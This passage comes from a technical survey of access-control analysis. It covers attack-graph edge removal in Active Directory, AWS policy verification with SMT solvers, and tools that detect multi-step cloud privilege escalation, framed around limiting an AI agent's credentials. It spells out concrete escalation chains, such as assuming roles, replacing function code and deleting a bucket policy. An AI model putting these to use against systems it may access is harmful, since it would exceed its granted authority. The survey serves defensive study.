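| 12,001 | 45,780 | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% | 37.6% |
| 3,015 | 12,775 | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% | 44.8% |

On two of the three graphs, doubling the budget did not improve the greedy method's results. This is probably because, as in the worked example, no single removal helps while the attacker has an equally good alternative.

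### Attackers who change course

The attacker in these models picks one path and stays on it. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) model an attacker who tries another edge when a step fails and stops only when they are detected, run out of options or reach the target. Goel (2023) had proved in *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* that finding the best defence against such an attacker is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, which researchers generally believe is harder than finding one.

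The 2025 method trains attacker and defender against each other. A neural network estimates the attacker's chance of success under a plan for removing five edges. An evolutionary algorithm keeps 100 plans, alters and recombines them, and retains those that score well and differ from the rest. The network trains on the new plans and then scores the next generation. This cycle runs 100 times.

On a graph of 500 computers, the resulting defence left the attacker with an 86.4% chance of success, compared with 86.3% under the best plan found by exhaustive search. The method was close to optimal on this graph, but five removals were too few to protect the network. On graphs of 1,000 and 2,000 computers, the attacker's chance was 45.8% and 37.8%, compared with 51.2% and 43.6% under a greedy defence. A simpler evolutionary algorithm that kept only the highest-scoring plans left the attacker with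 chances of 46.0% and 38.7%, so preserving diversity helped little. Each run on these larger graphs took 28 to 41 hours.

Guo, Goel and their colleagues got all their results from synthetic graphs, because companies keep their real ones secret. They generated most of the graphs with DBCreator, a tool from BloodHound's developers, and used only BloodHound's three original types of edge. They also chose at random which edges could be removed. In the graph of 5,997 nodes, only 339 could reach the target, under 6%. Even if SpecterOps' figure of 70% for real directories is too high, a real graph would probably shrink much less before the search begins, so the running times may not hold for real directories.

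### Permissions that people need

The set $E_b$ keeps necessary permissions out of the cut only if someone has already decided which edges are necessary. Ngo tested a program that lets the administrator make these decisions while it runs. It shows a whole attack path, the administrator picks one edge to remove, and the process repeats until no path is left or the program reaches a limit on the number of paths it can show. One test used a real directory with 125,444 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. Ngo had to guess each account's privilege level because the organisation's rules were confidential.

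The minimum cut in that directory was eight edges, but with a limit of 30 questions the program needed 18.6 on average. Ngo simulated the administrators' answers by choosing edges at random, favouring those that seemed safe to remove, which were often outside the minimum cut. The questions were short, at fewer than three edges per path. The program is guaranteed to close every path only if the administrator always agrees to remove an edge, so the guarantee fails if work depends on every edge of some path.

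Administrators can often remove an edge without stopping the work that relied on it. Dunagan and colleagues found scripts that logged in to every machine with one powerful account, which exposed that account on all of them. A script can instead remotely create a temporary local account on each machine, run its task there and delete the account. Converting one script took fewer than 20 lines of new code. Administrators can also change many settings remotely without leaving reusable credentials on the machine.

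For paths that have to stay open, Ngo proposes placing decoys to give defenders as much time as possible between an intruder's first contact with one and the loss of the directory. Decoys may well stop an attack in time, but they don't change the credential's authority.

### When the graph lacks an edge

An optimal cut of the modelled graph may leave attack paths open in the real network, because the graph can be missing edges. Suppose Service Desk members can also read a third server's administrator password in a shared folder, and the domain administrator logs on to that server too. The graph has no edge for the password, so the company removes only the group's rights on the first two servers, and all four members still have a path. The smallest cut is especially fragile because it includes no spare removals, so a single missing edge can leave a path open.

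Defenders can argue that revoking a permission opens no new path, so an incomplete cut still closes the paths it was meant to close. Heat-ray also cautiously assumes that every login it observed will happen again. Administrators confirmed that the edges they removed had existed, but this rules out only false edges, not missing ones. Ngo found that plans optimised for one snapshot perform poorly as the directory changes. Repeated scans help with this, but they find only the kinds of edge that the collector already looks for.

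For an agent's credential, where permissions are removed can matter more than how many are removed. Taking the agent out of Service Desk also protects the third server, even though nobody knew about the password, whereas removing the group's server rights does not. A cut close to the credential depends less on an accurate model of the rest of the directory, but it can still fail if the graph is missing an edge that starts at the agent's own account, such as the agent's own permission to read the folder.

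## Checking a single cloud access request with SMT solvers

An attack graph treats a permission as a fact that a collector can read from the directory. On a cloud platform, a permission usually results from several rules, so finding out whether a principal has it can require a calculation. AWS does this calculation with SMT solvers. A solver can cover every possible request, so it can give a true upper bound on what a set of policies allows, but only for single requests.

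### From a policy to a formula

AWS describes each request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource, and details such as the network address, then checks this description against the relevant policies. A policy is a list of statements. Each statement either allows or denies access and specifies the principals, actions and resources it covers, sometimes with conditions. AWS grants a request only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The order of the statements does not matter.

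Suppose a company keeps its files in one storage container, which AWS calls a *bucket*. It wants an AI agent to read everything there except customer records, and only from the office network. It attaches this policy to the bucket:

| | Allow statement | Deny statement |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Agent's account | Agent's account |
| Action | Read a file | Read a file |
| Resource | `files/*` | `files/customers/*` |
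| Condition | Address in 203.0.113.0/24 | None |

The asterisk stands for any run of characters, and 203.0.113.0/24 is the range of 256 addresses that share the same first 24 bits.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool that Amazon built to turn such policies into logical formulas. Let $p$, $a$, $r$ and $n$ stand for the principal, action, resource and network address of a request. The two statements and the whole policy become

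$$\begin{aligned}
A &:\quad p = \text{agent} \,\land\, a = \text{read} \,\land\, r \text{ starts with files/} \,\land\, n \in \text{203.0.113.0/24} \\
D &:\quad p = \text{agent} \,\land\, a = \text{read} \,\land\, r \text{ starts with files/customers/} \\
P &:\quad A \land \lnot D
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ is true of exactly the requests that the policy allows. Zelkova also adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the request carries a network address at all, since AWS requests do not always contain every detail. A longer policy has the same form, in which some allow statement applies and no deny statement does:

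$$P = \Bigl(\bigvee_i A_i\Bigr) \land \lnot \Bigl(\bigvee_j D_j\Bigr)$$

### Comparing two policies

Checking whether one given request makes the formula true is easy, and AWS does it every time somebody sends a request. An SMT solver works in the other direction and searches for a request that makes a formula true. Zelkova uses this to compare policies. Policy $P$ is no more permissive than policy $Q$ exactly when no request satisfies $P$ and fails $Q$:

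$$P \le Q \iff P \land \lnot Q \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

$Q$ can be a real policy or a limit that somebody wants to enforce, so users can write their requirements in the policy language they already know. In the example, the company wants to be sure that the agent cannot read any file with "customers" in its name. It writes this limit as a policy $Q$ that allows every request except the agent's attempts to read such a file. The solver then looks for a request that meets all of these requirements:

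| Requirement | Source |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file from an office address | $A$ |
| The file's name starts with `files/` | $A$ |
| The name does not start with `files/customers/` | $\lnot D$ |
| The name contains "customers" | $\lnot Q$ |

One solution is a request by the agent from 203.0.113.7 to read `files/backup/customers.csv`. The deny statement covers one folder, but the backup copy is in another, so the policy breaks the limit.

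The company could change the pattern in the deny statement to `files/*customers*`. The requirements would then contradict each other, because any name that starts with `files/` and contains "customers" matches the new pattern. The solver would report that no such request exists, which proves $P \le Q$ for every possible file name.

Backes and colleagues give a similar example from a university course, in which a policy lets everyone read the course folder but denies students the exam answers. The policy permits everything that a stricter policy for students and teaching assistants permits, as its writer might want. But it also lets anyone else on the internet read the answers, since the denial applies only to students. The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only whether one policy was less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Showing users the solver's example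 request was still future work.

### Strings, addresses and running time

Most of the difficulty comes from matching text patterns. Zelkova translates a pattern with one or two asterisks into simple tests of how a string starts, how it ends and what it contains. A string that matches `ab*bc` must start with "ab" and end with "bc", but "abc" passes both tests without matching, because its single "b" would have to count twice. Zelkova explicitly excludes such overlaps. Patterns with more asterisks, or with a question mark for exactly one character, need regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns.

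Network addresses are easier. Zelkova treats an address as a 32-bit number and compares only the bits that the range fixes, so a solver can quickly show that every address in 11.22.33.0/24 is also in 11.22.0.0/16.

The wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Good solvers can fail even on short patterns. Neither Z3 nor CVC4, the two general-purpose solvers in Zelkova, could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the second pattern is the same as the first except that it doesn't require a `b` right after the `a`.

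Amazon therefore wrote an extension of Z3 that converts patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. The extension was the fastest on only 525 of one million questions where a matching request existed, but on many of those the other two would never have finished. On another random sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, so the policies people write are evidently much easier to analyze than the worst case. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or cannot handle a construct.

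### From specifications to findings

Zelkova's comparison requires somebody to write down the limit, which few AWS customers could do well. They would also learn little from the answer, since a yes or no doesn't show whether the limit itself was right. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, replaced the question "is my policy correct?" with "who has access?". Their program produces a short list of findings, and an administrator decides which are intended. The program became the engine of IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019.

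The example policy has three statements. It allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The constants in the policy divide all possible requests into nine groups.

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
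| Any other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Listing the five allowed groups would be accurate but longer than necessary, because the organisation doesn't matter for network A. Real policies have many more fields, and the number of groups multiplies with each one. Stratified abstraction therefore starts with the broadest description, "any network, any organisation", and splits it only where needed. At each step, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that fits the current description but none of the narrower ones beneath it. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the program replaces it with narrower ones that each specify one more field, leaving out any that an existing finding covers.

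In the example, the broadest description fails this test because every allowed request involves network A, network B or organisation 2. The program then tries each of the two networks and two organisations alone. "Network A" becomes a finding because it includes requests from organisations that the policy doesn't mention, and "organisation 2" becomes one because it includes requests from networks that the policy doesn't mention. The program then checks the only remaining combination, network B and organisation 1, which is also a finding. The search takes six questions and gives three findings.

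The findings together cover every request that the policy allows and can cover a little more, so they form an upper bound. For example, "Organisation 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy refuses. An exact description would need exceptions, which are harder to review.

The researchers randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the program reduced the findings to at most a fifth of the number possible. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on every policy except one, which took 2.3 seconds. An administrator who judges every finding safe can conclude that the whole policy is safe. Checking the statements one by one would not justify this conclusion, because a deny statement can affect any of the allow statements.

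Access Analyzer's original default was to report only access from outside a *zone of trust*, which is either an AWS account or an organisation's whole group of accounts. This is a sensible way to find leaks, but an AI agent's role will often be inside the company's own account, so these findings would not include it.

### What counts as public

Block Public Access is even more automatic, since the customer only has to turn it on. It can then stop the customer from attaching a policy that would open a resource to the general public. Amazon therefore had to define "public" without knowing whom each customer trusts. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Block Public Access*, call the required property *Trust Safety*. The tool removes the parts of a policy that give access only to specific trusted entities, such as a particular account. If the rest of the policy still allows at least one request,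 the policy is public. The tool can usually decide this from the form of the policy, without calling a solver.

Network addresses did not fit this definition. A company may own millions of addresses, and a policy that admits them all isn't public in the ordinary sense, but a policy that lists hundreds of such ranges could admit the entire internet. As D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, Amazon talked to customers and decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more than $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) addresses. That number is the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns.

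Solvers are designed to find one solution to a formula, not to count them all. D'Antoni and colleagues get around this by sorting the addresses into groups that the policy treats identically. In their example, one statement admits a user named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7, another admits a user named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, and a third denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. AWS assigns account numbers but not user names, so the names do not make Alice and Bob trusted entities.

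| Group of addresses | Size | Can someone get access from here? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, as Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, as Bob |

The solver only has to test one IP address from each group, because the group's size can be calculated from its notation. In this example, 50,331,648 addresses have access, about three times the limit, so the policy counts as public. In a test on 700,000 policies that contained IP addresses, the better of two versions finished within three seconds on all but seven.

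The mathematics is exact, but the threshold for calling a bucket "public" is a convention. A bucket open to anyone at 16 million addresses still counts as "not public". That threshold may be acceptable for catching accidental exposure to the whole internet, but the resulting label gives an administrator little idea of who can read the bucket.

Timeouts matter because Zelkova runs while the customer waits for a policy change to take effect. If no solver finishes, AWS treats the bucket as public. This protects the data but can block legitimate users, including the owner of a smart lock that depends on the bucket. By 2022 AWS was generating a billion solver queries a day, up from a thousand five years earlier, so even rare failures affected customers. When AWS engineers tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, some queries that had worked before timed out. After they fixed that, cvc5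 took twice as long on many easy queries, so they ran both solvers.

### Several policies at once

One AWS request can depend on many policies. An *identity-based* policy is attached to a user or role, a *resource-based* policy is attached to a resource such as a bucket, and an organisation can set further limits on all its accounts. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains why analysing each policy separately and combining the answers gives wrong results. In the paper's example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a bucket in account 222.

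| Case | Ace's own policy | Bucket's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | Allows account 111 | Refuse |
| B | Allows the reading | Absent | Refuse |
| C | Allows the reading | Allows account 111 | Allow |

Suppose an analyst asks Zelkova whether each policy alone allows Ace to read the bucket. In both case B and case C, the answer is yes for Ace's policy and no for the bucket's. In case C, the second answer is no because the bucket's policy refers to account 111 and not to Ace. AWS refuses one request and allows the other, so no rule based only on these two answers can be right in both cases.

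The missing fact is that the bucket's owner can delegate access to an account, whose administrator can then pass it on to Ace. Amazon's newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, therefore checks the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account. Let $I$ be Ace's policy and $R$ the bucket's. If no policy denies the request, AWS allows it exactly when

$$I(\text{Ace}) \land \bigl(R(\text{Ace}) \lor R(\text{account 111})\bigr)$$

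The accuracy of any analysis of several policies depends on how closely its rules for combining them match AWS's authorization engine. Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 tests covering the possible combinations of policy types and individual allow or deny decisions. Their model's decisions matched the engine's in every test, which is strong evidence that the model is accurate, though not a proof. A separate program based on AWS's public documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. The tests did not cover the many ways of writing a single policy, because the researchers relied on Zelkova's years of use as evidence that it handles them correctly.

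The tool answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds and handles about two million a week inside Amazon. One team uses it to find every principal that existing policies allow to reach highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Another uses it to check that proposed organisation-wide limits neither allow forbidden access nor block access that applications need.

### Current checks in AWS and Cedar

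AWS customers can now run a similar analysis on their own accounts. AWS added *internal access findings* to Access Analyzer in June 2025, initially for storage buckets and two database services, according to Patel and Ivanou in *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*. The customer selects important resources, and the service lists the users and roles in the account or organisation that can access them. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the service evaluates identity-based and resource-based policies together with limits on the whole organisation and on individual roles. This analysis does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

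These findings are AWS's closest equivalent to a list of who can use a resource directly, and an agent's role would appear in them. AWS calls the results "access paths", but it appears to mean combinations of policies that permit a single request, not attack paths.

For access from outside, AWS says that the service errs toward false positives when it cannot fully decide whether a statement grants access. It also ignores the other account's configuration, so if a bucket's policy admits account 111, the service reports this even when nobody in that account could currently use the access. Both choices are right for an upper bound. But the service does not report access by Amazon's own services. It can also take up to 30 minutes to analyse a changed policy, so somebody who changed a policy to gain access could use it well before a finding appeared.

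Other checks can run before a change takes effect. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three of them:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| No new access | The new version of a policy allows nothing that the old one did not |
| Access not granted | The policy does not allow specified actions or access to specified resources |
| No public access | The policy of a resource does not open it to the public |

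The new-access check lets people use Zelkova's comparison without knowing logic. In an example from AWS, a policy fails because it grants the same actions as before but leaves out a condition. A policy that already allowed too much still passes if the new version allows nothing more. To set an absolute limit, a customer can supply a reference policy in place of the old version, as AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* notes. The reference policy then serves the same purpose as the policy $Q$ in the file example.

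AWS designed a newer policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Developers use it to control access inside their own applications. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools that translate Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The translator is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and AWS has proved that if the analysis concludes that a property holds, the property holds for every possible request, and if it concludes that a property fails, at least one request violates it. This is a stronger guarantee than the AWS tools described earlier provide, because they rely on testing for the accuracy of their models.

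For example, a photo-sharing application's policy lets users view photos they own and any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, which let owners view their photos, let users view image files and forbid access to private files. The comparison finds that the new version is less permissive, which is easy to miss. In Cedar, as in AWS policies, a prohibition overrides every permission, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The developer instead makes the privacy condition an exception to the rule about image files, and the tool then proves the revised policy equivalent to the original.

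This proof covers all users, photos and owners, but not who may edit the record of a photo's owner. Anyone who can change that record can gain access to the photo without changing the policy.

### Whether the guarantees are needed

In the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), Kaushik, who had built a simplified version of Zelkova from its published description, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, but warned that verification is only as strong as its specification and that comparing two policies is an awkward way to express broad requirements.

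Amazon's own results partly support the objection. Bouchet and colleagues wrote that Block Public Access usually doesn't need a solver. In D'Antoni and colleagues' test, over 71% of the policies were trivial, even though all of them contained IP addresses. A simple program that looks for risky patterns might therefore give the right answer for most customers most of the time.

Some of the remaining cases are easy to misread. Backes and colleagues describe two policies for a message queue. Each lets any principal send a message if the message's source is one particular topic. They differ only in that one adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request specifies no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Someone reading that policy would probably think the condition restricts access, and a pattern search would need a special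 rule for the prefix. Zelkova correctly classifies the policy as open to the world because its formula covers requests with no source.

Such cases matter to anyone who needs an upper bound, because one overlooked operator can make the bound false. Solvers are easy to use now that AWS offers the checks as a service, so the stronger part of Kaushik's criticism concerns the specification. In the file example, the solver proves that the agent cannot read any file with "customers" in its name. If a colleague saves the same records as `files/clients.csv`, the agent can read them even though the proof is still correct.

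The software company Stedi did want a guarantee. It had to be able to prove that its employees' accounts could never access customers' data. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe a checker that they built on Z3, largely following Zelkova's published design. For each role, it compares the role's policy $R$ with a policy $T$ that contains the access in question. It runs two tests:

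$$T \land \lnot R \text{ is unsatisfiable} \qquad\qquad T \land R \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

If only the left-hand formula has no solution, the role has all of the access. If only the right-hand formula has no solution, the role has none of the access. Otherwise the checker classifies the role as "inconclusive", which usually means it has some of the access.

Jeon and colleagues tested which roles could both read and write files. They found the three they expected and an unexpected fourth, for which the result was inconclusive. That role could read every file but not write any. Read access alone is a serious finding for a company that wants to keep employees away from customer data, so a cautious analyst should treat every role as having access unless the checker proves otherwise.

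Stedi's checker is slower and less complete than Amazon's. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, it took a median of 58 milliseconds and a maximum of 12.6 seconds. At the time, it did not handle conditions or resource-based policies. Leaving out conditions can make a bound false. A checker that treats a conditional allow statement as unconditional overestimates access, which is safe, but one that treats a conditional deny statement as unconditional may conclude that AWS will refuse requests it would allow.

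### What the proof covers

All of these tools prove a statement about every request $q$ against fixed policies:

$$\text{for every request } q:\quad P(q) \Rightarrow Q(q)$$

This analysis bounds a principal's current permissions but not its authority. In the build example, a solver could correctly prove that the agent's account cannot read customer records, although the agent can get to them in a few steps. AWS would allow each step under the policies in force at the time, but by the end, the proof would cover only the original policies and principal, which would no longer describe the agent's access.

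Jeon and colleagues faced the same problem, because an employee might assume one role, then another, and eventually a role inside a customer's account. Stedi copies its organisation-level policies into each customer's account, and the checker then examines every role there instead of searching for such chains. Any chain that leads to the data through a role in that account must end in a role that can access the data, so an unexpected role with access reveals a danger however many steps lead to it. But the check doesn't rule out a chain that ends in an expected role. To rule that out, Stedi would also have to establish who can assume the expected roles and who can change the policies that determine this.

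## Chains of requests that change permissions in cloud identity systems

In Hu and Khurshid's model of the Capital One breach, the role of the attacker's virtual machine (the machine role) could not read customer records, and a check of that single request would have correctly shown that AWS would refuse it. But the machine role could assume a second role, the storage role, which could read them. Checks of those two requests would have correctly shown that AWS would allow both, but the bank would have had to combine the results to see that the machine role could reach the records through the storage role.

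AWS's own policy simulator has the same limitation. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) points out that the simulator evaluates one action by one principal in one account at a time, and gives an example of a chain that the simulator cannot show. A user with few privileges changes the code of a cloud function (a small program that AWS runs on demand) to gain the function's role. With that role, the user sends a command to a virtual machine, reads an identifier from a settings store and uses it to assume a role in another account. In SpecterOps' experience, policy reviews tend to miss such chains because no single step looks interesting.

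A program that searches for chains must decide whether AWS would allow each request, as Zelkova does. It must also work out what each request changes, because later requests may depend on the change.

### Five ways to gain a permission

Hu and Khurshid group the relevant changes into five categories. The table gives an example of each category and the number of TAC's 219 rule templates in it.

| Category | Example | Templates |
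|---|---|---|
| Permission request | A user attaches a more powerful policy to their own account | 15 |
| Permission delegation | A user updates a stack, and AWS's deployment service gives a function a new role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | A user joins a group and receives its permissions | 6 |
| Code execution | A user replaces a function's code, and the new code runs with the function's permissions | 42 |
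| Credential takeover | A user creates an access key for a colleague's account and acts as the colleague | 7 |

Role assumption counts as inheritance, so the Capital One attack needs only that category. Delegation and code execution account for 191 of the templates, probably because many AWS services can run code or assign roles. A reviewer who looks only for permissions to edit policies, groups and passwords would therefore miss most ways to escalate privileges.

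### Tools built on known patterns

In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of the security company Rhino Security Labs published a list of 21 permissions or combinations of permissions that allow privilege escalation in AWS. Pacu, the company's toolkit for penetration testers, checks for those 21 patterns. Cloudsplaining, a policy scanner from the software company Salesforce, draws on the same research, according to Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings*. Neither tool follows chains, so if Alice can assume a role that matches a pattern, they report the role but not Alice.

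PMapper, a tool from the security consultancy NCC Group, builds a graph of users and roles, with an edge wherever one can authenticate as another. To find who can use a resource, it checks the access of each user or role, then the access of every other user or role reachable from it in the graph. NCC Group gives the example of a user who cannot read a file but can launch a virtual machine that can read it.

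In September 2021, the security company Bishop Fox used IAM Vulnerable, a set of deliberately insecure configurations that anyone can deploy in a test account, to compare these tools on 31 escalation paths. It also examined how each tool handles AWS's rules.

| | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths found, out of 31 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Follows chains | Yes | No | No |
| Checks which resources a permission covers | Yes | No | No |
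| Handles deny statements | Yes | Yes | Only within one policy |
| Handles conditions | No | No | No |
| Handles organisation-wide limits | Yes | No | No |

Cloudsplaining examines one policy at a time. If one policy lets a user launch virtual machines and another lets the same user choose a machine's role, Cloudsplaining misses the escalation, which needs both permissions.

Patterns can also produce false positives, because a permission may be useless unless other conditions hold. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) gives the example of permission to change a cloud function's code. An attacker gains nothing from this permission if the account has no functions, or if none of them has a role. Even a function with a powerful role is no help unless something runs it. Datadog lists the permissions to change and run a function together as a separate path, because an attacker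 with both doesn't need anything else to run it.

The list of known paths has grown quickly. Datadog's catalogue had 65 paths in December 2025, including 27 that none of the open-source tools it evaluated detected. One path that PMapper misses goes through the code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, presented at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec in June 2026, described over a dozen more that a researcher had found with AI and confirmed with automated tests.

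### Searching for sequences of requests

A pattern search can also overlook a chain made of familiar operations. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two policies. The first lets a department's administrator role create and change any role whose name begins with `dept2/`, except the administrator role itself. The second lets only roles whose names begin with `dept1/` read a bucket of classified files, and denies everyone else. Somebody who controls the administrator role can still read the files in five steps:

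1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
2. Give the new role full permissions over storage.
3. Assume the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, including its deny statement.
5. Read the files.

Shevrin and Margalit find such sequences with *model checking*, a method that explores the possible states of a system to see whether it can reach a bad one. A state $s$ records the organisation's current policies, roles and groups, along with the principals whose credentials the attacker holds. Let $I(s)$ mean that $s$ is the starting state, $T(s,s')$ that one permitted request turns $s$ into $s'$, and $B(s)$ that the attacker has reached the target. For attacks of $k$ requests, the program gives a solver the formula

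$$I(s_0) \land T(s_0,s_1) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1},s_k) \land B(s_k)$$

A solution to the formula lists the attacker's requests in order. If there is no solution, the program increases $k$ and tries again. $T$ includes the rules for combining policies, so a solution contains only requests that AWS would allow under the policies in force at each step.

The model simplifies what an attacker can write by treating each policy as unchanged, rewritten or deleted. It assumes that a rewritten policy allows everything, since an attacker who can edit a policy would choose the most permissive text. For each name, the model records only which patterns in the organisation's policies the name matches, so names that match the same patterns are interchangeable.

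Treating names this way lets a solver for yes-or-no variables do the search, which makes it much faster. In an account with 600 to 700 resources, the program found a planted five-step attack in 38 seconds, while a version that reasoned about text had not finished after 20 minutes. Across 80 accounts averaging about 200 resources each, finding a two-step attack took six and a half minutes.

The method is called *bounded* because the search stops at some largest $k$. With a bound of ten, finding nothing means the model contains no attack of ten or fewer requests, but there could be one of eleven. A fuller version of the algorithm can sometimes rule out attacks of every length by proving that $k$ safe steps in a row always lead to another safe step. Shevrin and Margalit left out this proof step because they wanted to find attacks. The model also allows only a fixed number of new roles and other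 resources, so the search can miss an attack that needs more.

These limits matter little to a security team looking for the likeliest attacks, which tend to be short, but they matter more for an agent's credential because a program can easily send eleven requests or create dozens of roles.

A bank's security team tried the tool on about 100 accounts that were not yet in production. It ran 141 searches for principals that could read or write particular files and message queues. The tool found at least one route in 99 searches and none within ten steps in the other 42. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those were intended access. The other 40% had two or more steps, so checking only the final request would not have revealed them. Only two routes had five steps.

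Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. One arose because somebody had copied a policy from another account without changing the account number, so the policy's deny statement blocked nobody. Changing one policy usually closed most of the routes to a given target.

*Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) builds a model of this kind for Google Cloud. *CloudLens* (2024) looks for attacks on AWS using AI planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

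### Following permission flows

Shevrin and Margalit had to write a separate logical description for each AWS operation in their model. TAC avoids this by treating every escalation as a flow of permissions between *entities*, meaning users, groups, roles and services. A *permission flow* from one entity to another gives the second all of the first's permissions. A flow can be open, such as from a group to each of its members, or closed, such as from a group to each user who could join it.

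A template specifies the types of entity where a flow starts and ends, and the operations that can open it. For example, one template covers flows from a group to a user, and anyone with permission to add users to the group can open these flows. Some operations attach a policy directly to a user instead of linking two entities. TAC represents the policy's permissions as an extra entity with a flow to the user, so that the same rule can handle both cases.

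TAC combines the templates with a customer's configuration to make a *permission flow graph*. Each node is an entity labelled with its permissions, and each edge is an open or closed flow. The labels include only the target permission and permissions that can open a flow, since the others cannot help an attacker get closer to the target. Let $A(e)$ be the permissions of entity $e$, and let $F$ be the set of open flows. One round of propagation gives each entity

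$$A'(e) = A(e) \cup \bigcup_{(d,e)\in F} A(d)$$

Each entity keeps its permissions and gains those of every entity with an open flow to it. TAC repeats this step until no entity gains a new permission, a state called a *fixed point*. The attacker's entity then uses its permissions to open more flows, and propagation starts again. TAC reports an escalation if the attacker's entity obtains the target permission.

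In the Capital One example, the attacker's entity is the virtual machine and the target is permission to read the records.

| Stage | Open flows to the machine | Machine's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | From the machine role | None of its own |
| After propagation | From the machine role | Assume the storage role |
| The machine assumes the storage role | From both roles | Assume the storage role |
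| After further propagation | From both roles | Assume the storage role, read the records |

A search that followed only open flows would stop at the second row. TAC finds the attack because it also computes which flows the machine can open with its new permission. Unlike BloodHound's post-processing, TAC reapplies its rules after every permission gain.

### TAC's results

Hu and Khurshid tested the 2026 version of TAC on 533 configurations. They generated 500 with a language model and took 31 from IAM Vulnerable. The other two came from real companies through a security startup. TAC found an escalation in all 533. The table shows the share that each tool missed.

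| Test set | Configurations | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| IAM Vulnerable | 31 | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Real | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every tool finished most runs within a second. TAC took under 40 seconds on the largest real configuration, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions. Both real cases required at least five steps.

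A second version of TAC is for customers who don't want to disclose their whole configuration. It sends the customer questions about whether a particular entity has a particular permission, and the customer may decline to answer. A neural network picks the questions most likely to reveal an escalation. This version missed 57% of the synthetic cases with at most ten questions and 27% with at most 100. It found both real cases within 60 questions.

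The results for the older tools on IAM Vulnerable (22, 21 and 19 paths found) are credible because they match the numbers Bishop Fox reported in 2021. But Hu and Khurshid's explanation of PMapper's misses is doubtful. They write that PMapper does not cover code execution or credential takeover at all. In Bishop Fox's test, however, PMapper detected that an attacker could replace a function's code and create a colleague's access key, which are Hu and Khurshid's own examples of those two categories.

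TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because every configuration in the test contains an escalation, and a program that always reported one would also have missed nothing. At least two of the four tools can also report paths that don't work. Pacu and Cloudsplaining ignore which resources a permission covers, and Bishop Fox warns that both list paths with missing preconditions. This contradicts Hu and Khurshid's argument that false positives need no measurement because all four tools report only working paths.

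TAC may produce false positives too. Its published rules allow a single permission to open a flow, but launching a virtual machine under a chosen role takes two permissions, and the role must also accept that use. If the program follows these rules exactly, it could report an escalation for a user who has only one of the two permissions. Testing it on configurations known to be safe would show whether it does.

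The synthetic cases are also not independent of the templates, because both draw on AWS documentation. The language model also worked from published studies of escalation and all 31 IAM Vulnerable cases. An escalation that the documentation doesn't reveal would probably be missing from both the cases and the templates. Still, the test shows that the templates cover publicly known escalations much better than the older lists of patterns do. The test used 206 of the 219.

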